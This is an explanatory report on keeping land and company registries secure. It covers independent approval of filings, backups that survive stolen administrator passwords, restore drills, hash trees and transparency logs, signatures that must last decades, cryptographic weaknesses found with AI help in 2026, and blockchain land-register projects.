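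A second approver has to be independent of the person filing. Since September 2024, medical examiners in England and Wales have reviewed the cause of every death that a coroner does not investigate. The government introduced this mainly to improve patient safety, but a single doctor's stolen login should also no longer be enough to register a false death. Independent approval is harder to require for company filings because many firms have only one director, who may have died or be in dispute with the shareholders. The registry could ask for an existing director's approval and, if none came, accept other evidence after a delay.

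Rate limits work best against crude bulk filing. A registry can cap how many changes one account makes in a day, with higher limits for accountants who act for thousands of clients. The group in Neidle's example would file for only 20 companies a week and could spread the filings over several accounts, so the registry also has to look for shared addresses, devices or phone numbers. After the discovery in Northern Ireland, Companies House set its systems to flag every application from the affected area for extra checks.

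Alerts about filings cost little to send, but they have to reach the right person. Companies House offers a free service called Follow, which emails users whenever someone files a document for a company they have chosen to follow. Nobody is alerted if no one follows the company, and the service covers only changes that appear on the public register. A hijacker could therefore change the company's registered email address, which is not public, without setting off an alert. An automatic message to the old email address, the old office and every director the filing removes would close much of that gap.

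When someone registers a false death, a message to the supposedly dead person would usually expose the fraud, because a living victim can object. This would have failed in Hawaii, where Kipf faked his own death. A message to the doctor whose login he used would have been more likely to work, since the doctor would probably have known that they had not certified the death.

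## Backups that survive an attacker with administrator rights

An extortionist who has a registry's administrator password usually tries to delete the backups before demanding money, because a registry that can restore its data has little reason to pay. The intruder at ANCPI, the Romanian land agency, deleted backup files along with about 100 virtual machines. According to Rescana, the government's technical report lists "Inhibit System Recovery" among the attacker's methods. That category, from a public catalogue of hacking techniques, includes deleting backups. A registry therefore needs at least one backup that its administrator accounts cannot delete, whether a person or an AI model is using the stolen password.

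### Which copies a stolen password can destroy

Many registries use replication, which sends every change to a second database within seconds. If a disk fails or one building burns down, the second database takes over. But replication copies deletions too, so an attacker who wipes the first database soon wipes the second.

A snapshot preserves the state of a disk or virtual machine at one moment. Staff can restore it in minutes, for example after a faulty update. But snapshots usually sit on the same storage system as the original, and an administrator can delete both from one console. A separate backup server is safer only if it has its own accounts. At ANCPI, the same administrator passwords worked on several devices and services.

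Immutable storage prevents anyone, even an administrator, from changing or deleting data before a set date. Some products offer a weaker setting that lets specially authorised users remove this protection, and an attacker may steal one of those users' passwords. An attacker who cannot delete existing backups can still stop new ones from being made and wait for the old ones to expire. If the backups are encrypted, an attacker can make them useless by deleting the only key.

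An offline copy is usually a tape or disk that staff disconnect after each backup. Once it is disconnected and in a locked room, an attacker can't access it with an administrator password. But it is vulnerable while connected, and a patient attacker can change the backup program to write unreadable files to every new tape.

| Type of copy | Main use | What a stolen administrator password can do |
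|---|---|---|
| Replication | Keeps the service running after a breakdown | Destroy both databases |
| Snapshot | Reverses a recent mistake | Delete it, unless a separate lock protects it |
| Backup server on the network | Restores lost files and servers | Delete the copies if the same accounts work there |
| Immutable storage | Survives deliberate deletion | Stop new copies, but not delete old ones if the strict setting is on |
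| Offline copy | Survives deliberate deletion | Spoil future copies, but not reach those already disconnected |

### The 3-2-1 rule and its extensions

The usual advice, known as the 3-2-1 rule, is to keep three copies of the data, including the working copy, on two different devices or kinds of storage, with one copy at another site. The rule comes from a time when people worried mainly about broken disks and fires. A registry with a live database, a backup server in the same building and a replica in another city follows the rule, but if one administrator account controls all three, an attacker who takes over that account could destroy every copy.

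Backup companies have therefore extended the rule to 3-2-1-1-0. The extra 1 stands for an offline or immutable copy, and the 0 for no errors when staff test a restore. Official advice has moved the same way. After the Romanian attack, the country's cybersecurity directorate (DNSC) recommended immutable and offline backups on the 3-2-1 model, with regular tests, according to Hulea. The #StopRansomware Guide from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, also recommends offline, encrypted copies and regular tests. For cloud backups, Britain's NCSC adds that customers should be able to restore an older version if later ones are corrupt.

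Who has access to the backups matters as much as the number of copies. CMS advises that no single compromised account should give an attacker control of the main databases, the backups and the administration systems together. The backup system should also have its own list of users. If it takes its accounts from the organisation's domain controller, an intruder who controls that server can create an administrator account for the backups. CMS also suggests automatic alerts when someone touches the backups or deletes a lot of data. An alert on Monday 13 July might have warned ANCPI's staff some hours before they found the damage on Tuesday morning.

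### What happened to the copies in Romania, Slovakia and Ukraine

Accounts differ on how much backups mattered in Romania. According to bne IntelliNews' *Cyberattack cripples Romania's land registry, freezing property market before VAT deadline* (2026), Kela and other researchers reported that the attacker had deleted the land registry database and that offline backups at several locations had helped ANCPI recover. But DNSC found no sign that the attacker had reached that database. If DNSC is right, the property records survived mainly because the attacker did not reach them, and the offline copies were a fallback.

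ANCPI's statements on this point are confusing. *ANCPI cyberattack (2026)* (Hulea, 2026) reports that the agency said its data were safe, but also that it was restoring the database from backups. It may have loaded a copy as a precaution, or it may have meant the smaller databases behind its applications. The agency has not said how many offline copies it had or how old they were. It is also unclear whether the copy at its second site in Brașov was offline, or whether the same administrators could have deleted it.

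The evidence from Slovakia comes mostly from opposition politicians who met the heads of the land registry and the National Security Authority on 14 January 2025. *Opposition*, a report by the state news agency TASR, gives their account. Jan Horecký said the registry had four backups, of which the attackers had compromised one. The attackers wanted €12 million, which the state did not pay. The politicians had no obvious reason to make the registry look well prepared, since some were calling for its chairman to resign. But they were repeating what officials had told them, and no published technical report confirms it.

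A few days earlier, the Slovak technology site Živé.sk had said that the registry lacked comprehensive backups for a quick recovery. Property Forum's *Slovak real estate cadastre malfunctions after cyber attack* (2025) repeated the claim, with a warning that recovery could take weeks or months. Both accounts may be true, because a registry can have three good copies of its data but no copy of the servers and settings it needs to use them. Services took several weeks to return, which fits that explanation.

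In Ukraine, the attackers claimed to have destroyed everything they could reach, including backups on servers in Poland, according to Kryzhnyi (2024), in *Ukraine recovers key notarial registers affected by Russian cyberattack*. The justice ministry said it had lost no data. By 30 December, eleven days after the ministry announced the attack, the registers of powers of attorney, inheritances and special notarial forms were working again. Some usable data must therefore have survived, but not necessarily the Polish backups, because the ministry could have restored the registers from another copy or from undamaged originals.

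### Recovery point and recovery time

Two measurements describe how well a restore works. The recovery point is how much recent data the restore loses, and the recovery time is how long it takes. A registry that copies its data every night can lose up to a day of changes, however quickly its staff restore the copy.

The number of applications that staff have to enter again is

N = a × h

where a is the number of applications the registry receives per working hour and h is the number of working hours since the last clean copy. TECH-ARROW's *Cyberattack on the Romanian Land Registry* (2026), a software vendor's article, puts Romanian home sales at 150,000 to 170,000 a year. Taking 160,000 sales, 250 working days and an eight-hour day gives 640 sales a day, or 80 an hour. The true workload is higher, because registries also handle mortgages, inheritances and other land.

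| Age of the last clean copy | Working hours lost | Sales to enter again |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 1 | 80 |
| One working day | 8 | 640 |
| One week | 40 | 3,200 |
| Four weeks | 160 | 12,800 |

Re-entering 3,200 lost sales at 15 minutes each would take 800 staff hours, or a week's work for 20 people. Staff would also have to restore the original order of applications, because two creditors may have applied on the same afternoon and the earlier one usually ranks first. They can do this only if the applications themselves survive. A registry can protect them by sending a copy of each one to immutable storage as it arrives.

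In Slovakia, the newest backups dated from Friday 3 January, and the attack came on the morning of Sunday 5 January. An opposition politician warned that the backups might therefore be incomplete. The concern was reasonable, but the gap was probably small. The backups would have missed almost nothing if the registry made them on Friday evening, and up to a working day of changes if it made them that morning. Any electronic applications sent over the weekend would also be missing.

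The newest backup is not always safe to restore. The Romanian intruder spent more than 86 hours inside the network before anyone noticed, so a server backup from that weekend might have contained the intruder's tools. Restoring a copy from just before the break-in would have lost only about ten working hours of records, or some 770 sales at the rate above, because most of the 86 hours fell outside office hours. A registry can often avoid that loss by reinstalling its programs from a trusted source and taking only the property data from the newer copy, once the data have been checked.

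For Romania, the recovery time was the greater problem. E-Terra, the agency's main application, was down for 20 working days. At 640 sales a day, that would have held up 12,800 sales even if the registry had lost no entries. The Romanian Government's *Comunicat de presă* (2026), issued on 27 July, explained that several teams were rebuilding parts of the system that depended on one another. Final tests could begin only after the move to the government's cloud and a full restart of the database. Three other state bodies also had to test its security.

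A registry also needs to decide what counts as recovery. Ilie (2026) reported in *Aplicația e-Terra a fost repornită parțial* that when e-Terra restarted at 3 p.m. on 11 August, it still could not issue extracts from the land register. A technician might consider the system recovered at the first successful login, before a buyer waiting for a mortgage can get an extract.

After a backup is restored, work done while the registers were down still has to be entered, because no backup contains it. Ukraine's justice ministry gave notaries five business days to record what they had done without the registers.

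### When every backup contains the alteration

A deletion is obvious, so staff can look for a copy from the day before, but an altered record may go unnoticed for longer than the registry keeps its backups. Suppose the registry keeps daily copies for 90 days. An intruder changes the owner of a house on 1 March, and the true owner finds out on 1 October, 214 days later. The oldest remaining copy dates from early July, so it and every later copy show the wrong name.

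Keeping some copies for longer is an inexpensive improvement. The registry could keep daily copies for three months, monthly copies for several years and one copy a year permanently. But it can't simply restore February's register, because that would erase seven months of genuine entries, or more than 90,000 sales at the Romanian rate. If staff know which house is affected, they can look up its entry in the old copy, compare it with the archived deed and correct only that entry.

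Restoring the register is much harder when staff know that an intruder had access but not what the intruder changed. They have to rebuild it on a separate system, starting from the last copy made before the break-in or, if there is none, from the first registration of each property. They reapply every approved application since then, in the order of the day list, and compare the result with the live register. An altered owner's name will show up as a difference with no application to explain it.

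The registry has to restore its records from the applications for registration. Replaying the database software's own log of changes is far quicker, but the log may include the intruder's change, and the replay would then repeat it. The registry also has to store the applications where someone who can edit the database cannot edit them. If the applications exist only as scanned deeds, people will have to read them.

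Replaying also produces some false alarms, because staff sometimes correct a spelling or carry out a court order without an ordinary application. It does not find false entries, because these have an application behind them. It also does not help if the starting copy was already wrong, so the registry needs independent evidence of what that copy contained, such as published hashes.

Horecký said that comparing Slovakia's surviving backups would guarantee the recovery of working data. Comparison can expose a damaged copy, but if someone had altered an entry before the registry made any of the copies, every copy would contain the same false entry.

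### Copies in another country

A government that fears invasion may want to keep a copy of its registers abroad. In 2017 Estonia and Luxembourg signed an agreement to set up a "data embassy", a group of Estonian servers in a data centre in Luxembourg. Luxembourg's authorities need Estonia's permission to enter the space, much as they would for an ordinary embassy. The servers hold copies of important databases, including Estonia's land, business and population registers, and Estonia can run services from these servers if its data centres at home fail.

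Ukraine had much less time. Its law required the state to keep certain data on servers inside the country until parliament relaxed the rule in February 2022, about a week before Russia's full-scale invasion. Amazon then brought in suitcase-sized storage devices, which officials used to send data out of the country, including land and population records. Microsoft also moved government data to its cloud. It later reported that an early Russian cruise missile attack had targeted a government data centre.

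The Estonian arrangement gives stronger legal protection than an ordinary cloud contract, because a cloud company must obey courts in its home country and may suspend a customer's account. But a contract is quicker to arrange, which mattered more to Ukraine at the time.

Neither arrangement protects a copy from a stolen password, because servers that can take over a country's services need a network connection and an administrator. If the attackers' claim about the Polish backups is true, someone with the right access could still reach those copies, even though they were safe from missiles. A country with a data embassy still needs separate administrator accounts for it and an offline or immutable copy.

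### Paper and microfilm

Hackers cannot encrypt a paper deed over the internet. Microfilm, which holds tiny photographs of documents on a roll of film, is just as safe from them and takes up much less room. A person can read it with a light and a magnifying lens, even if the software that managed the records no longer exists. Well-made film can last for centuries in a cool, dry store.

Rebuilding a register from paper or film is slow. If a clerk needed five minutes to find, read and type in each of the 27 million titles in England and Wales, the work would take 2.25 million hours, or a full year for about 1,300 people. Film also shows the register only as it stood on the filming date. Paper and film are more useful for settling a dispute about one property, or for checking a sample of entries after a restore. A registry that returns or destroys original deeds after scanning them loses part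 of this protection unless it puts the scans on film or in immutable storage.

### The copy that South Korea did not have

On 26 September 2025 a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea. The fire shows what happens when an important system has no second copy, though no attacker was involved. Officials first said 647 government systems were out of service, then raised the number to 709 after restoring the system that held the inventory of systems.

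The fire destroyed G-Drive, an online store where civil servants kept their working documents. It held about 858 terabytes and had no backup outside the building. The government said the system was too large for one. Some final documents survived because officials had also filed them in a separate approval system, but drafts and supporting papers did not. The Ministry of Personnel Management was among the worst affected because its staff had kept all their work on G-Drive.

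A land register's text is small and easy to copy every night. Scanned deeds and maps take up far more space, so a registry short of money may be tempted to leave them out of its backups. If it did, then after a fire or a wipe it would still have a record of who owned each house, but it could no longer produce the documents that support each entry or rebuild the register from them.

### What a restore drill has to show

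A registry can find such gaps by practising a full restore. Restoring one file from last night's backup shows only that the backup is readable. The drill should start with empty equipment and assume that every current password, server and replica is gone. Staff collect the offline copy, decrypt it with a key stored elsewhere and follow printed instructions. They also need a printed list of the systems to rebuild, which would have helped the South Korean officials.

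The testers then measure the recovery point, which is the time of the newest entry in the restored register, and the recovery time, which runs from the start of the drill to the first correct official extract. ANCPI first expected e-Terra back on 19 July and missed that date by more than three weeks. Security checks caused some of the delay, but the missed date also suggests that nobody had timed a complete rebuild.

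A restored register may open normally and still be incomplete. Testers should compare the number of titles, owners and mortgages with totals recorded before the backup, and check that each entry links to its plan and scanned deeds. They should also compare a random sample of entries with extracts that the registry issued earlier. They should then run an imaginary sale through the restored system, from the official search to the new owner's extract, and confirm that two competing applications keep their order.

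Someone other than the backup administrator should choose the sample for a restoration test and judge the result. *Platformele cu bazele de date ale ANCPI sunt furnizate de Oracle* (Păvălașc, 2026) reports that ANCPI had no outside company to administer, maintain or secure its central database, so its own IT staff were responsible. CMS recommends reporting the results of restoration tests to an organisation's management. A registry's report should give the measured recovery point and recovery time next to their targets, and name every system left out of the test.

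## Detecting altered records with hashes and public logs

Comparing the live register with a backup exposes an altered entry only if the backup still holds the correct version. Hashes can provide independent evidence of what a record used to contain. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes if the data change. If a registry publishes hashes where its own staff cannot rewrite them, an outsider can check years later whether a record has changed since its hash was published.

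### How an administrator can change a record unnoticed

A bribed employee might silently alter a register by replacing an owner's name directly in the database, or by deleting a mortgage so that a house looks free of debt. An intruder with a stolen administrator password can do the same with one command. Nobody has proved that the attackers of the Romanian, Ukrainian and Slovak registers silently altered any records, with or without AI.

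Most databases can keep an audit log, a list of who changed what and when. It works well against ordinary users, but an administrator can often switch the log off, make the change and switch it on again, or delete the line that records the change. Sending each line immediately to a separate server helps if different people run that server with different passwords. This might not have helped much at ANCPI, the Romanian land agency, which reused its administrator passwords. Even with a well-run log server, a buyer or court still has to trust the registry's staff.

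### From one hash to a chain

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a record of any length into 32 bytes. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to write a different record with the same hash as an existing one.

Storing each hash next to its record gives no protection against an administrator, who can replace both. In 1991 Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, researchers at the American telephone laboratory Bellcore, proposed linking the hashes of successive documents. If rᵢ is record number i, H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to", then

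hᵢ = H(rᵢ)

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ hᵢ)

Each link c depends on the one before it, so changing record 2 changes c₂ and every later link. An administrator could still recalculate the whole chain, which takes a computer about a minute for 30 million records. The registry therefore has to publish the latest link somewhere it cannot rewrite, a step called anchoring. Haber and Stornetta explain in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management* that the scheme's security depends on one-way hash functions and on certain hash values remaining reliably available. Surety, the company they founded, began printing a weekly hash in the classified pages of the New York Times in 1995. To alter an earlier record undetected, a forger would then have to replace the copies of the newspaper in libraries.

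A hash chain is awkward for checking a single record. Connecting an early record to the latest published link requires the hash of every record in between. For 30 million records with 32-byte hashes, that is up to 960 megabytes.

### Four records in a Merkle tree

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes the proof far shorter by combining hashes in pairs. With four records, the tree looks like this:

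```
                         root
                  H(1 ‖ h12 ‖ h34)
                 /                \
              h12                  h34
        H(1 ‖ h1 ‖ h2)       H(1 ‖ h3 ‖ h4)
          /       \             /       \
        h1         h2         h3         h4
     H(0 ‖ r1)  H(0 ‖ r2)  H(0 ‖ r3)  H(0 ‖ r4)
```

The 0 and 1 distinguish records from pairs of hashes, so nobody can pass off a pair as a record. The registry publishes only the root.

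To prove that record 3 is in the tree, its owner needs h4 and h12 from the registry. The owner calculates h3 from their copy of the record, combines it with h4 to get h34, and combines h12 with h34 to get a root. If this root matches the published one, the record is the one the registry logged.

A proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of records the tree can hold. For n records the number of hashes is at most

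⌈log₂ n⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Since 2²⁴ is about 16.8 million and 2²⁵ about 33.6 million, a register of 30 million entries needs 25 hashes, or 800 bytes.

The tree also makes damage faster to find. If the registry keeps a trusted copy of last night's tree, staff can rebuild the tree from the live data, compare the two roots, and follow the branch that differs. They reach a single altered record after 25 levels, without checking the other 30 million one by one.

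### What the registry has to log

A registry could fail to detect altered records if it hashes whatever the database contains each night. If an intruder changed an owner's name in the afternoon, that night's hash tree would include the new name as though it were correct.

Each log entry has to come from an approved application. When a caseworker approves a sale, for example, the system adds the hash of the new register entry and the application number to the log. A separate team then recalculates the hash of every live title each night and compares it with the last one logged for that title. If someone has altered the title without adding a log entry, the hashes won't match. To avoid the mismatch, an intruder has to add an entry, which stays in the log permanently with an application number that an auditor can look up.

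After a legitimate sale, the seller could show a second buyer a genuine proof of ownership from before the sale. To prevent this, the registry can publish two roots, one for the history of all changes and one for a tree with a single current entry per title. The buyer's lawyer then asks for a proof against today's version of the second root.

### Proofs that outsiders can check

The best-known public logs of this kind record website certificates, the digital documents used to verify a website's identity. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, and created false ones for Google and other sites. Engineers at Google then designed Certificate Transparency, which puts certificates in public logs so that website owners can spot any they didn't request. *RFC 9162*, published by the internet standards body IETF, specifies the system's second version.

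Certificate Transparency uses two kinds of proof. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, as in the example of record 3. A consistency proof shows that today's log still contains everything in an earlier version, in the same order.

Suppose the four-record log grows to six. The new root is

new root = H(1 ‖ old root ‖ h56)

where h56 combines the hashes of records 5 and 6. Someone who saved the old root needs only h56 to check that the new tree contains the old one unchanged. If the registry had altered record 2 in the meantime, no value of h56 that it could practically find would make the calculation work. Logs of other sizes need more hashes, but the number grows as slowly as for an inclusion proof.

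When a log accepts a certificate, it normally returns a signed timestamp as a receipt. According to the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a late draft of the standard, anyone who has seen the receipt can later request an inclusion proof, and if the log does not supply one, that is evidence that it is not working correctly. This check need not delay anyone. A land registry could give the buyer a similar receipt with the confirmation of registration, and the buyer's bank could check it that evening.

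### When a registry shows two versions of its log

Inclusion and consistency proofs don't reveal whether a registry is showing different logs to different people. A dishonest registry could keep one log in which Anna owns a house and another in which Boris does. It would show the second log to a bank that is about to lend Boris money and the first to everyone else. Both proofs would be valid for each log, so neither Anna nor the bank would notice anything wrong unless they compared roots.

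Independent witnesses can compare roots for users. A witness is an organisation outside the registry, such as a university, a bankers' association or a neighbouring country's registry. It keeps a copy of the last root it signed, asks for a consistency proof from that root to the new one, and signs the new root only if the proof is valid. Users' software then rejects any root without enough witness signatures.

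If a root needs signatures from k of n witnesses, two conflicting roots need 2k signatures, so at least 2k − n witnesses must sign both. With five witnesses and a threshold of three, one dishonest witness could be enough to get both roots accepted. A threshold of four raises the minimum to three dishonest witnesses, but the registry can no longer publish a valid root if two witnesses are offline. A witness that signs both roots also leaves evidence of its misconduct.

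A witness has little work to do because it handles only hashes, not the deeds themselves. But the witnesses need to be independent in practice, since five servers run by one contractor for the registry would add almost no protection.

### Estonia's timestamps

Estonia has protected state records with published hashes since 2012. After large cyberattacks in 2007, the government adopted a system developed by Guardtime, an Estonian company. The register of wills and inheritances was among the first to use it, and the land and business registers followed.

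A government office sends Guardtime's servers the hash of a record and keeps the record itself. Every second, the servers combine the hashes received from all customers into one tree. They add its root to a permanent series and return a timestamp containing the path from the office's hash to the root. Guardtime periodically publishes a hash of the whole series in newspapers, including the Financial Times. An auditor can later recalculate the path from the record to the printed value without relying on a secret key held by Guardtime or the state.

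Timestamping with published hashes makes it possible to detect changes to records and to the logs of who opened or changed them. An administrator can still change a medical record or erase their name from the access log, but the altered file no longer matches its timestamp. Promoters often call the system a blockchain, although its security comes from hash trees and publication rather than from a currency or a network of miners.

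The timestamps do not keep data secret. In July 2021 Estonian authorities announced that a hacker had downloaded nearly 290,000 identity photographs from a state database. Checking the photographs against hashes would not have revealed the theft, because the hacker only read the data. A timestamp also cannot restore an altered record. The office needs a good backup for that, and it can use the hash to identify the correct copy.

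### Truth, checking and harmless changes

A hash cannot show that a record was true when the registry logged it. If a fraudster uses a forged passport to obtain a false entry, the log preserves that entry just as it would a genuine one. Jesse Kipf's false death record in Hawaii would have had a valid proof. The log also preserves errors that were already in the register when logging began, so a registry should compare a sample of entries with the original deeds before it publishes its first root.

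A log can still help expose a false entry if the real owner sees it, but owners rarely look. England's free alert service covers only a small share of titles, and few people would install software to check hashes. The registry's auditors and banks will have to do the routine checking. Banks have money at risk and already employ people who can do this work.

Harmless changes can also cause alarms. If a new version of the software stores dates differently or replaces "Street" with "St", the hash changes even though the facts are the same. The registry has to define exactly which fields it hashes and in what form, and keep that definition for as long as it keeps the records. Otherwise a move to a new system, such as ANCPI's move to the government's cloud, could produce millions of harmless mismatches and hide a real alteration among them.

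### Keeping personal data out of the log

Publishing the hash of a birth record may reveal the record. Suppose a stranger knows a woman's name and town of birth but not her date of birth. A century has about 36,500 dates, and a computer can hash a guess for each in well under a second. The guess whose hash matches the published one gives her date of birth.

The standard defence is a salt, a long random number that the registry stores with the record and includes in the calculation:

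h = H(salt ‖ record)

With a secret 128-bit salt, the stranger would have to try up to 2¹²⁸ salts for every date, which is impossible in practice. Each record needs its own salt, so that revealing a salt to prove one entry does not expose the others.

Salts also make it easier to erase data. Removing a hash from an append-only log would break later proofs, but the registry can leave the hash in place and delete the record and every copy of its salt. Nobody can then use the hash to guess what the record contained. European data protection law limits the right to erasure where an authority needs the data for a public task. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that an Italian businessman, Salvatore Manni, had no general right to have his details removed from the company register. A registry may still have to remove data it recorded unlawfully, and lawyers may disagree about whether a leftover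 hash counts as personal data.

The registry can reduce the problem by publishing only roots and giving each hash to the person concerned. That protects privacy best, but outsiders cannot watch for new entries themselves.

### Signatures on deeds that must last a century

An electronic deed depends on a digital signature as well as on the register entry. Since July 2022, German notaries have stored electronic versions of their deeds in a central archive designed to keep them for 100 years, far longer than any digital signature method in use today has existed.

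The signer uses a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If a later discovery lets someone calculate the private key from the public one, that person can sign a new deed and date it 2026. A court in 2070 would then have trouble telling the forgery from a genuine deed. In 2017 Estonia learned of a flaw in the chips of about 750,000 identity cards that made such a calculation possible with much less computing power than expected. It suspended the affected certificates and issued new keys.

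The archive can protect old signatures by proving that they existed before the method failed. RFC 4998, an internet standard from 2007, describes how to do this with an "evidence record". The archive builds a Merkle tree over its deeds and obtains a signed timestamp, T₁, on the root. Before the signature on T₁ becomes unsafe, the archive obtains a second timestamp with a stronger method:

T₂ = timestamp on H(T₁)

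This costs little, because the archive does not have to open the deeds again. If the hash function H itself is weakening, it must read every deed and hash it with a new function, H′, together with the earlier evidence:

T₃ = timestamp on H′(H′(deed) ‖ H′(T₁, T₂))

Each renewal has to happen while the previous method is still sound, because a timestamp obtained after that method is broken could be applied to a forged record. An archive that misses a renewal during a long outage or a budget cut may not be able to repair the gap.

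Hash functions have failed before. In 2017 researchers produced two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function. They had to construct both files together, so they could not use the method to forge a match for an existing, genuine deed. That limit gave archives some time to re-hash their collections, but a fraudster who drafts a deed can prepare both versions in advance.

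### What AI changed in 2026

AI has made it harder to estimate how long a signature method will stay secure. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for an American standard. Claude Mythos Preview, working with a non-specialist researcher, found and verified the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

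The model found a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK, which halves the effective key size. Breaking the smallest version now takes 2³⁸ steps, about 67 million times fewer than the 2⁶⁴ expected. Larger versions remain impractical to attack. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) notes that HAWK was still experimental. No registry therefore had to replace deeds signed with it, and its designers withdrew it. In *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, published on the blog of the security company Entrust, Wetmore (2026) argued that this was how the evaluation should work. That is fair, but two years of review is a short test for a method that may have to protect deeds for a hundred years.

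Two factoring results in September put pressure on RSA, a much older method. An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who finds the primes has the private key. On 3 September Eric Lu announced that he had factored RSA-260, an 862-bit test number (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). AI agents helped him (kjfriedo, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*). The previous record dated from February 2020 (Gudipati, 2026, *50286...78379 (130-digits)*). On 19 September Stephen Weis factored the 896-bit RSA-896 with Claude. He published both primes in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026), so anyone can confirm the result by multiplying them.

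The usual RSA key has 2,048 bits. The best published method for factoring a large number N on ordinary computers takes roughly

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

steps. By that formula, a 2,048-bit key takes about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896. Weis's calculation used about 30 years of work by a single graphics processor, spread over many processors for ten days, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*. The longer key would therefore need around a trillion such years. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, likewise puts it out of reach of ordinary computers. The estimate assumes that nobody finds a better method, and HAWK is a reminder that AI models can find one.

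On 2 December 2026, three American agencies, ONCD, NSA and CISA, announced that AI companies had disclosed weaknesses in cryptography already in use. The agencies did not consider these an immediate and widespread threat. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had found the weaknesses separately, and added that the new post-quantum standards did not share them. Neither the agencies nor the companies named the affected methods. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collected outside guesses, several of which point to 256-bit elliptic curves, a family of methods common in electronic signatures. One expert inferred this from the wording of official guidance and another cited an unnamed source, so it is unconfirmed but still a reason to prepare.

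NIST (2026), the American standards institute, advised organisations to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that an executive order requires the most important US government systems to use these methods for signatures by 2031. The NSA suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot change yet.

The new signature standards may also weaken over time. In November Anthropic shared a new attack on the mathematics behind one of them, ML-DSA. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps on a quantum computer, so it is no practical danger. The assessment still advises combining methods that rely on different mathematics, and building systems in which one method can be replaced quickly. A registry could, for example, add a signature made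 with SLH-DSA, a standard that relies only on hash functions. Its signatures take up at least 7,856 bytes, which is a burden for a busy website but small compared with a scanned deed.

A registry can protect the deeds it already holds before the affected methods are named, by building one hash tree over the whole archive and printing the 32-byte root in a newspaper. Someone who later recovers a notary's private key could still sign a false deed dated 2026, but could not produce a proof connecting it to the printed root.

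## Land registers on a blockchain

Since 2015, companies and governments have announced blockchain projects for land records in at least six countries. A blockchain is a list of records grouped into linked blocks, and many computers keep identical copies of it. Each block contains a hash of the one before it, so others who hold copies will notice if someone changes an old block. Some projects only publish hashes of an ordinary register on a blockchain, while others would make a digital token the legal title to a house. This difference matters most when a court has to undo a forged sale.

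### Who can add a block

Anyone can keep a copy of a public blockchain such as Bitcoin's and compete to add the next block. Competitors, called miners, use computers to guess the answer to a numerical puzzle, and the winner adds the block and earns bitcoins. To rewrite an old block, an attacker would have to redo the puzzles for that block and every later one faster than the honest miners add new blocks. This takes more computing power than all the other miners combined.

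On a permissioned blockchain, only approved organisations can sign and add blocks. Such a blockchain is faster and uses far less electricity, but its security depends on those organisations protecting their keys and not conspiring, just as a transparency log's security depends on its witnesses.

### Three ways to use a blockchain

In the simplest design, called anchoring, the registry keeps its own database and regularly writes a hash of it to a blockchain, similar to how Estonia's timestamping company prints one in a newspaper.

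A more ambitious design puts the whole sale on a permissioned blockchain. The estate agent, buyer, seller and banks sign each step there, and the registry uses the result to update its register.

In the most radical design, the law would treat a token as the title to a house, so transferring the token would transfer the house. A token is a unit on the blockchain that only the holder of a particular private key can transfer.

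| Design | Who can write | Who can correct | What an attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored hashes | The registry | The registry, in its own database | The registry's systems to alter an entry, and the blockchain's history to hide the change |
| Shared workflow | The parties to a sale, with approved organisations confirming each step | The registry, alone or with the other organisations, depending on the rules | The seller's electronic identity to make a false entry, or enough organisations' keys to rewrite the history |
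| Token as title | Whoever holds the token's private key | Only that person, unless the program gives an official an override | The owner's key or the official's override key |

### Georgia and Honduras

Georgia's National Agency of Public Registry began a pilot with the blockchain company Bitfury in April 2016. The project added a permissioned blockchain to the existing registry without replacing it, according to Trend, an Azerbaijani news agency. According to Exonum, Bitfury's blockchain platform, the registration process stayed the same, with a timestamping service added. A buyer's ownership therefore still depended on the registry entry, and the timestamp only helped prove what that entry had contained.

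*Georgia Advances Land Registry and Real Estate Tokenization Following Dubai* (Sikder, 2025) reports that the registry used the Bitcoin blockchain for more than 100,000 property transactions in 2017. Anchoring can therefore work on a national scale, though the figure does not mean that 100,000 homes changed hands on Bitcoin.

The Honduran project is known mainly for its announcement. In May 2015, news spread that Factom, an American startup, would build a blockchain land register for the government with a partner, Epigraph. By December, Factom was calling the project "stalled", according to CoinDesk's *Blockchain Land Title Project 'Stalls' in Honduras*. CriptoNoticias, a Spanish-language cryptocurrency site, reported on a document showing that the two sides were still negotiating and had never concluded the deal reported in May. Factom's Peter Kirby said the project was political and that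 governments move more slowly than everyone would like. The Honduran project therefore provides no evidence of how well a blockchain register works.

### Sweden's shared workflow

Sweden already had a trusted digital register, but property sales were slow. Lantmäteriet, the land registration authority, often approved the buyer's title three to six months after the parties signed a binding contract. Until then, the register did not show the sale. From 2016 the authority tested a remedy with the blockchain company ChromaWay, the telecoms company Telia, the consultancy Kairos Future and, later, two banks.

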